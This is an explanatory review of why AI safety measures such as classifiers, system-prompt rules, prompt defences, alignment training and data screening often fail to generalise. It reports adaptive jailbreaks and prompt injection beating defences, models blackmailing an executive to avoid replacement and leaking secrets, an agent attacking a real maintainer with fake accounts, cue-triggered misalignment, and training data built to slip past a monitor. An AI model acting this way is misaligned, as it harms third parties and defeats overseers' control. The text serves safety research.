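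These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, who did not test this system. Most of the filters they broke were small, and their search program had access to a confidence score. Anthropic's classifiers are larger and read the whole exchange. They also cover a narrow subject, which makes it easier to block a lot without annoying most users. A defence against all harmful requests could not be as strict.

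### Raising the attacker's cost

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that every frontier system the UK AI Security Institute has tested can still be jailbroken, but for some models the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The gains came from deliberate work on safeguards, and a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

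A company that serves millions of people benefits when a jailbreak takes 7 hours instead of 10 minutes, even though Nasr and colleagues would still count the system as broken. Many people who would try something for 10 minutes won't spend a working day on it, and long attempts give the company more chances to notice and close the account. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that got past Anthropic's older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

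This protection is limited because one person can spend the 7 hours and publish the result, after which everyone else needs only minutes. Automation also reduces the effort, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Jailbreaks also don't always make a model less capable. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, cites OpenAI's documentation that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported.

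Much then depends on how fast a company can repair a break and how much the repair hampers other users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such repair. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had given attackers little new capability. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle new ones.

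The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 already had a deliberately wide "safety margin", blocking many probably innocent requests so that fewer dangerous ones got through. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions, and that a weaker model answered in those cases. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the classifier study, which is a share of queries, not sessions, and comes from classifiers for a different subject. Cybersecurity is especially hard to screen because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. In September 2026, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, and no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

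OpenAI has also made the model itself more resistant to jailbreaks. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests without help from the outer safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would still succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore also reports a stricter measure in its system card, in which the model passes only if it withstands every attack within a given budget, and Astra did better than earlier models on this too. In production, an attacker would also have to get each request past the classifiers, which OpenAI warns will sometimes block legitimate security work.

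## Safety instructions in the system prompt

A safety instruction takes a minute to write, while refusal training requires a training run and a good classifier requires a lot of data and computing power. A bank can add "never reveal one customer's details to another" to its assistant's system prompt, see the effect on the next request, and delete the line if it causes trouble. The bank can do this even if it rents the model from another company and has no access to the weights.

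### How an instruction affects the answer

Let s be the system prompt, u the user's message, d any documents or tool results, and w₁ to wₜ₋₁ the answer so far. The probability of the next token depends on all of them:

p(wₜ | s, u, d, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The system prompt s is in this expression for every word of the answer, so it can affect the five-hundredth word as well as the first. But the user's message, the documents and the answer so far are also in the expression, and the formula gives s no priority over them.

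Models have to be trained to give some instructions priority over others. The usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, puts the system prompt first, then the user's message, then text from tools, such as web pages. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this ranking to test models in six languages.

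*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to follow the system prompt when a user prompt conflicts with it. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts in a training set to create such conflicts. Training then rewarded the model for following the system prompt and rejecting the conflicting part of the request, while still helping with the rest.

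A model may break the rules in its system prompt even though it can usually repeat them and explain what they mean. Reciting a rule only requires copying or paraphrasing a line of the prompt, but during a task the model may have to weigh that line against the user's request, the documents it has read and its own plan. Training may have made the model very good at answering questions about rules but bad at resolving these conflicts.

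### Following a rule when someone objects

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight models handled 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. A program checked the answers. Each model followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the system prompt gave one instruction and the user gave the opposite, they followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

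They also put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of placing one in the system prompt. For Gemma 4 31B, moving an instruction to the system prompt made the model 45 percentage points more likely to follow it over the other. For two Llama models, doing so made this 26 and 29 points less likely. A system prompt that stressed its own authority raised compliance by 27 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed it in Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker of the two Llama models. A company that moves its assistant to a different model therefore can't assume that its safety instructions will keep working.

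A classifier using Llama's activations predicted with 97% accuracy which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and its wording. As in the medical experiment, a signal that predicted the model's behavior was little help in changing it. On four of the conflicts, steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13% to 16%, while an average of four other directions raised it to 53%.

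These rules concern format and style, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether safety rules behave the same way. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) included rules about disclosing information and using tools. McCauley, Kan and Martin work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. Overall compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across 32 model configurations. It averaged 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when text from a tool contradicted the user.

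When users contradicted the system prompt, models did worst on rules about which tools they could call. This weakness matters because a developer would write this kind of rule to keep an agent from deleting files or sending money. Results were more encouraging for text from tools, where several models resisted injected requests for unauthorised actions better than injected text meant to change the language or facts of their answers. McCauley and colleagues also added warnings to the system prompt that tool results are untrusted. The warnings helped some models, to a degree that depended on how the injected text reached the model.

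Many system prompts contain dozens of rules, and small failure rates add up. If a model follows each rule 94% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all ten rules in a list of ten only about 54% of the time. Failures probably cluster in difficult requests, which would make the figure higher, but a long list might also make the model follow each rule less often.

A developer who uses a language model to check compliance may not notice the failures. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. On a set of examples where the system prompt and the user often conflicted, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing because they tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user. Training a model with rewards from such a judge would teach it to ignore its system prompt.

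### Prompt defences against attackers

Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked consist only of text added to the prompt. Two of them, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, are meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting adds special markers around the trusted text and an instruction to pay extra attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task.

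With Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching in place, the attack success rate was as low as 1% on a standard benchmark for agents, which uses a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. People in a competition also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

The third defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks. It uses an automated search, rather than a human writer, to find a safety prompt that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it, one 96% of the time and the other 98%.

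Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without these defences. The added text blocked particular attacks but did not stop any general type of attack. This isn't surprising for RPO, which is optimised against a list of attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching have a more general aim, but a reminder to focus on the user's task doesn't help the model recognise which actions the task requires.

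### Rules that agents break unprompted

The bank assistants in the previous section exceeded a transfer limit in their instructions when a customer simply asked for a larger transfer. An agent can also break a rule without being asked, because the rule keeps it from reaching its goal.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the system prompt told the model to serve American interests. The model then read that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. In another, a rival company asked for confidential military blueprints. No model blackmailed anyone when it had neither a conflicting goal nor a threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and leaked the blueprints in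 96% when it had both.

The researchers then added three rules to the system prompt, against endangering people, using personal affairs as leverage, and giving confidential information to outsiders. The rules reduced blackmail to 37% of runs and leaking to 75%, with 100 runs in each condition. When the model broke the rules, it probably had not misunderstood them, since models in these experiments often wrote that an action was unethical before taking it.

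The goal stated in the system prompt may matter more than the prohibitions. In a version of the leaking scenario without the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. The company's plans also differed between these two conditions, so the wording of the goal may not account for the whole gap. Still, a developer might do better to avoid giving an agent a single overriding goal than to prohibit each harmful way of pursuing it.

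Anthropic designed these scenarios to leave the model no harmless way to reach its goal, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave in practice. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

A more realistic case came from the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

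*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) replayed this run to find out what would have stopped the attack. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the system periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. Some were facts, such as that the internet connection was live. Others stated outright that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions.

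When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every run.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit order therefore worked far better than giving the model facts from which it could have drawn the same conclusion. With only 25 runs, though, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

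The replay is an imperfect test of system prompts because the researchers put the order in the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that developers would often put it in the system or user prompt instead. The edited summary also still listed the attack among its suggested next steps, so the model received contradictory text. A clear rule in the system prompt might have worked better. But agents on long tasks have to work from such summaries, which can be wrong. The original summary in this case referred to real people as "personas".

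Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

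The replay also gives some evidence about how a model's grasp of its limits changes over a long task. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. In 18 runs, another model judged that the results of Mythos 5's actions were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they supported a link in only one run.

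Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They describe their evidence for that cause as indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a developer who checks an agent's understanding of a rule at the start of a task can't rely on the answer for the rest of it. But the result comes from one model in one scenario, and it doesn't show how quickly an ordinary chatbot becomes less likely to follow its rules over a long conversation.

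### Lower averages and worst cases

Safety prompts can still reduce harmful behavior. In the tests on Phi-3 Mini described earlier, a safety system prompt nearly halved the success rate of a multi-turn jailbreak, although it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In the blackmail experiment, adding three lines of instructions cut the blackmail rate by more than half.

A prompt can also restore some of the safety lost in later training. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned on harmless examples of agents at work became more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate on harmful coding tasks fell from 20% to 3%. The researchers then used another model to write and select a short safety text, which they added after each user's prompt. The refusal rate rose to about 70%, while success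 on harmless tasks fell only from 84% to 79%. With WildGuard, a separate guard model, used alone, the refusal rate was only 27%.

The position of the text can matter a great deal. In tests by Hahm and colleagues, a web-browsing agent built on Llama 3.1 8B had a refusal rate of 14% when optimised text followed the user's prompt and 79% when optimised text began the model's reply. This fits the finding that refusal depends heavily on an answer's opening words. A developer who can edit only the prompt may therefore miss most of the benefit, though the Gemini result shows that some models respond well to a prompt alone. Hahm and colleagues didn't test their method against attackers who adapt to it.

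These benefits are reductions in an average. Let f(x) be the chance of harm in situation x, and p(x) the share of use in which that situation arises. The average rate of harm is

Σ p(x) × f(x)

whereas the worst case is the largest value of f(x) for any situation that can occur. A safety prompt can greatly reduce the average by reducing f(x) in common situations, and leave the worst case where it was.

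Suppose an email assistant receives 100 messages a month containing a well-known prompt injection copied from the internet, and one from an attacker who has studied its defences. Assume all 101 attacks succeed without protection. With Spotlighting, at the rates Nasr and colleagues measured, about one of the copied attacks succeeds, and the adaptive one almost certainly does too. A few lines of text therefore cut the monthly total from 101 to about 2, which is a large improvement for so small a change. But the adaptive attacker can still choose the most valuable mailbox and send the message again next month.

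The average is the right measure for accidents and casual misuse, because nobody is searching for the situation in which the prompt fails. The worst case matters more when an attacker is determined or an agent could do serious damage in a single run, and limiting it requires a safeguard that still works when the model ignores its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that the institute's test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests.

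## Training and data screening that pass their own test

A safety instruction has to override the rest of the prompt every time the model answers, so developers would rather train good behaviour into the weights. The obvious way is to find a situation where the model misbehaves, collect many examples of a model behaving well in it, and train on them. Another approach is to screen the training data. If a model learns bad behaviour from bad examples, removing those examples should prevent the behaviour.

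A developer can test training by putting the model back in the bad situation, and test data screening by running the screen over the data and checking that nothing bad remains. Neither test measures generalization, which is how far a model carries what it has learned into new situations. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalization the fundamental challenge of AI alignment.

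### Training on the test scenario

Anthropic tried to train away the blackmail described in the previous section. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models. The main measure was the average result on three honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Anthropic had pre-trained both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither model could have learned about the test from the published report.

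The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the unethical option. Every transcript showed the right choice, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

They then improved the answers by generating them with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the temptation. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

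Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit that covers a much wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots, and training on the scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour there. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would therefore wrongly think the problem was solved. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on these scenarios. The model's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from the training examples it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

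Training of this kind also stops the test from revealing broader problems. The high blackmail rate had been evidence of a broader problem, but after the training Anthropic no longer had that evidence, even though much of the problem remained.

### Advice, documents and stories

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval, and Claude helps them think it through. The dataset consists of ordinary chats, whereas in the honeypots the model acts on its own with software tools.

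| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
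| The same advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

Training on the advice data matched the results of training on the largest set of scenarios, with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the separate audit.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change a model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The documents imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. After some general chat training, the best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of runs, which is still far from safe. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the models started from a different point.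 Neither the constitution nor the stories covered the blackmail scenario, so the improvement must have come from generalization.

Later training can undo a fix, as fine-tuning did with unlearning. To check for this, the researchers put four versions of a Haiku-class model through reinforcement learning. The benefit of the documents lasted, including on a lighter version of the audit. But this was a weak test, because the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model less harmful. Long training on coding tasks, which rewards completing the task, might erode the benefit.

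Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how its work is scored. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports their caution, reporting that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect models from the broader misalignment that can follow from reward hacking.

### Why some training carried over

Kutasov and colleagues think a model has to learn why a behaviour is right, and the table gives some support for this. With similar scenarios and the same good conduct, adding ethical reasoning to the answers reduced misbehaviour from 15% to 3%. The last step in producing the advice data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training, so making the training data unlike the test achieved little by itself.

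Including good reasoning in the training data doesn't seem to be enough either. The larger set of scenarios included it and nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots, but didn't help on the audit. The advice data, which combined careful explanations with situations unlike the test, did best. It's hard to say which part mattered more, because none of the scenario datasets had answers rewritten against the constitution. A fair comparison would rewrite the answers in the same way for both kinds of situation.

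In a small experiment, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied some of its good behaviour to the character of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in situations safety training didn't cover, a model falls back on what pre-training taught it about AIs, including science fiction in which they turn on people. On this view, training on a scenario covers one more situation, while stories about good AIs change what the model falls back on. This fits the results, but the researchers say they don't fully understand why the documents work so well.

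Training methods developed using benchmarks also sometimes improve behaviour more broadly. In another Anthropic project, AI agents acting as researchers devised training methods for ten kinds of alignment failure. Their best method improved benchmark scores, and the gains carried over to a multi-turn audit called Petri and to a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic cautions that audits like Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

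These successes may be unusual. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*). By then, Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for about a year, starting with Opus 4.5.

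### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. The first two are mixing good examples with the bad ones and training on good examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. The model should then attribute the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it.

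All three remedies greatly reduced misbehaviour on the standard test questions, often to almost nothing. The researchers then reworded the questions to resemble the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip.

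The table shows three experiments with insecure code. In the last, the user always gave a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code, such as teaching. This setup is close to inoculation prompting.

| Training | Model | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
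| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Material for a class | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data hid the problem most. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. Training on good chats afterwards worked much better. Only about one answer in 240 was misaligned, even with the cue. The effect of the classroom cue varied by model, and in GPT-4o it produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

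Inoculation prompting can make the unwanted behaviour stronger when the inoculation prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that trains GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in a particular format. With inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so in at most 1% of answers to such prompts, but when they put the inoculation prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. That prompt had told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and some models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt one. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and the behaviour returned only with prompts very close to it.

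Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models, which learn mainly from answers they wrote themselves. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts that were only similar, or that asked for the opposite, no longer had any effect. This suggests the problem is smaller in practice than in the worst experiments, though training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

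A developer who knows which training examples were bad can test the model with prompts that resemble them, but one who didn't notice the bad examples doesn't know which cue to try.

### Screening the training data

Screening the training data should avoid this difficulty, because a model can't learn from an example it never sees. It worked well against hazardous biology, where the removed papers contained the dangerous knowledge. Bad behaviour is harder to screen out, because a model can learn it from text that looks harmless.

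In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data meant to get past a monitor much like Anthropic's production ones and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough tries it succeeded, mainly by disguising the misaligned behaviour as fiction or role-play. Jailbreak filters failed in much the same way when Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to them.

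The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defences at Anthropic, so the result doesn't measure how often such data gets through in practice. Screening out all fiction about AI would also remove material that makes models safer, since stories about well-behaved AIs were among the most useful training data in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

A screen can also fail because the effect of an example depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training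 data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

The added lists were clean by any standard, and a trial run on the suspicious lists alone would have shown nothing wrong. Training longer on the suspicious lists alone did not produce the effect, so the extra training steps don't explain it. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with a harmful trait. They trained the model on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt, and 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they mixed in clean examples, that figure rose to 15.7%, but the rate under a normal prompt didn't change.

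They explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is

a × task + b × name

where "task" measures how far a prompt resembles a request for numbers and "name" records whether it mentions Michael. Training chooses a and b to fit the examples while keeping a² + b² small. Let the task be the stronger feature, with a value of 3, and the name have a value of 1. In the suspicious lists the two always occur together, so the only requirement is that 3a + b = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. In an ordinary conversation with Michael, the task is absent and the tendency is just 0.1. The clean lists have the task without the name and no tendency towards German, so they require 3a = 0. That leaves a = 0 and b = 1, and the name alone is now enough to trigger German.

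If this explanation is right, clean examples that contain the cue should have the opposite effect, because they teach the model not to produce the bad behaviour when the cue appears. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that replacing some of the bad answers under an inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced the unwanted behaviour under that prompt in every setup tested. Clean data can therefore strengthen or weaken a hidden behaviour, depending on whether the data includes the cue.

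### How far the results extend

Clarke and colleagues used language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and results differed even between these two. With enough of the suspicious lists, Google's Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German without any clean data, so a trial run on those lists alone would have revealed the problem. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment in much larger commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those models are now old. Their datasets were also far more concentrated than what a company is likely to train on by accident.

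The percentages from such experiments probably don't apply to current models, but the warnings require less evidence than the remedies. One model that passes the standard questions and misbehaves when asked for a Python string is enough to show that the standard questions can miss a problem. A remedy has to work on the model a company releases, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how their remedies change with scale. Opus 4.5, the first production model to receive their full treatment, scored 0% on the blackmail tests. Mythos 5, a later model that presumably had similar training, still submitted malicious code to a stranger's project during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. That situation was very different from the blackmail scenario, which involved a fictional office and an executive's affair. More capable models may also recognise a honeypot as a test.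 Researchers have studied this complication most closely in training against scheming.

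## Why a convincing mechanism misleads

An intervention reduces harm only if the signal it changes affects what the model does and no other part of the model restores the old behaviour. It must also leave good behaviour alone and withstand attempts to get round it by people who want harmful output. A persuasive mechanism is usually evidence for only one of these conditions. The interventions described so far failed at different points, and most of their failures fall into six kinds.

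### Six breaks between mechanism and outcome

A model can represent a fact without using it. A probe could read medical hazards from Qwen's activations, yet turning up the features associated with hazards corrected none of the model's misses. The labels on such features can also mislead, because they describe the texts that activate a feature and not its effect on the output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's steering work on Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context.

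Training can suppress a behaviour and leave its source in place. Training on ten harmless texts restored the biology knowledge that RMU, an unlearning method, seemed to have erased. Models trained to write insecure code had stopped giving misaligned answers, but gave them again when a prompt resembled that training data.

Another pathway can compensate for the change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work on backup components, which normally do nothing on a task but become active when researchers disable the usual ones. Refusal seems to have some redundancy too, since removing one refusal direction left other components in place. Redundancy helps refusal survive attacks, but it also makes harmful behaviour harder to remove.

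An intervention can also have unintended effects. The unlearning method RMU caused Llama-3-8B to lose safe biology knowledge along with the dangerous kind, and a steering vector meant to produce well-formatted JSON made Llama 2 answer harmful requests more often.

An intervention can fail when an attacker works around the part of the system that the developer changed, or when a new setting doesn't involve that part. Attackers deliberately worked around the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Failures also occurred without a deliberate attempt when models that refused harmful requests in English answered them in Indian languages, and when a bank assistant that respected a limit in chat broke it once it had a money-transfer tool.

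Finally, developers sometimes build the proximal measure from the same data as the intervention. The researchers in the medical experiment tested their steering vector on the cases they had used to compute it, and RPO's safety prompt came from a search against a list of known attacks. A good score then shows that the fitting worked, which is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

### A fix that works and still adds harm

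An intervention with a real mechanism can still do harm if several small things go wrong between the mechanism and the outcome. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a week and 100 of them end in harm. Its engineers find an internal signal linked to the harmful cases and build a fix that changes it. When they check those 100 cases, the fix has changed the signal in 90 of them.

Only 30% of the failures depend on that signal, however, so the fix could prevent at most 27 of them. Another part of the model compensates in half of those, which leaves 13.5 prevented on average. The fix also breaks 0.2% of the 9,900 requests that would have gone well, which adds 19.8 harms. The weekly total rises from 100 to 106.3.

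In general, if H requests end in harm and G go well, the change in harm is

G·b − H·a·d·(1 − c)

where a is the share of failures in which the fix alters the signal, d the share that depend on the signal, c the share of those that the model compensates for, and b the share of good cases that the fix breaks. The formula assumes that a, d and c are independent of one another.

Even with a more reliable mechanism, this fix would add more harms than it prevents. If it altered the signal in every harmful case, it would prevent 15 harms and still add 19.8. The engineers would do better to find out what is compensating for the fix, because without that compensation it would prevent 27 harms.

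They could easily miss the problem by testing on too many dangerous requests. On a benchmark with 500 requests that would otherwise end in harm and 500 that would go well, the same fix prevents 67.5 harms and causes one. At these rates, it reduces total harm only where more than about 1.5% of requests would otherwise end badly. Safety test sets often contain a far higher share of dangerous requests than ordinary traffic does, so they give too little weight to b.

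### Changing behaviour through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues found that even a direct test showing that changing a signal changes the output can give a false picture of how a model works.

They studied activation patching. In its usual form, researchers run a model on one text, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another text. Suppose they save activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert them into "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted activations seem to carry the location. Researchers can also patch a single direction v, of length 1, and leave everything else as it was:

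h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v

Here h_A holds the activations from the first text and h_B those from the second.

A toy network shows what can go wrong. It turns a number x into three activations (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third activation. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

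Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second activations, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5. The patch produces this result by using the difference between the inputs in the first activation, which is disconnected from the output, to switch on the second, which is normally dormant. A researcher could easily mistake this direction for one that carries the input.

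Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the correct next word is "Ann". Earlier research had traced how the model passes along the position of the repeated name and found that one layer contributed almost nothing to this. Makelov and colleagues used an automated search to find a direction in that layer that would make the model predict the wrong name. For comparison, they also searched in the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

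The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What the patch replaced | In the unimportant layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

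In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as they should if the model uses the direction. In the unimportant layer, patching one direction had a large effect, even though replacing all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect vanished once the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Such directions are probably common, because at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in this kind of layer are disconnected from the output.

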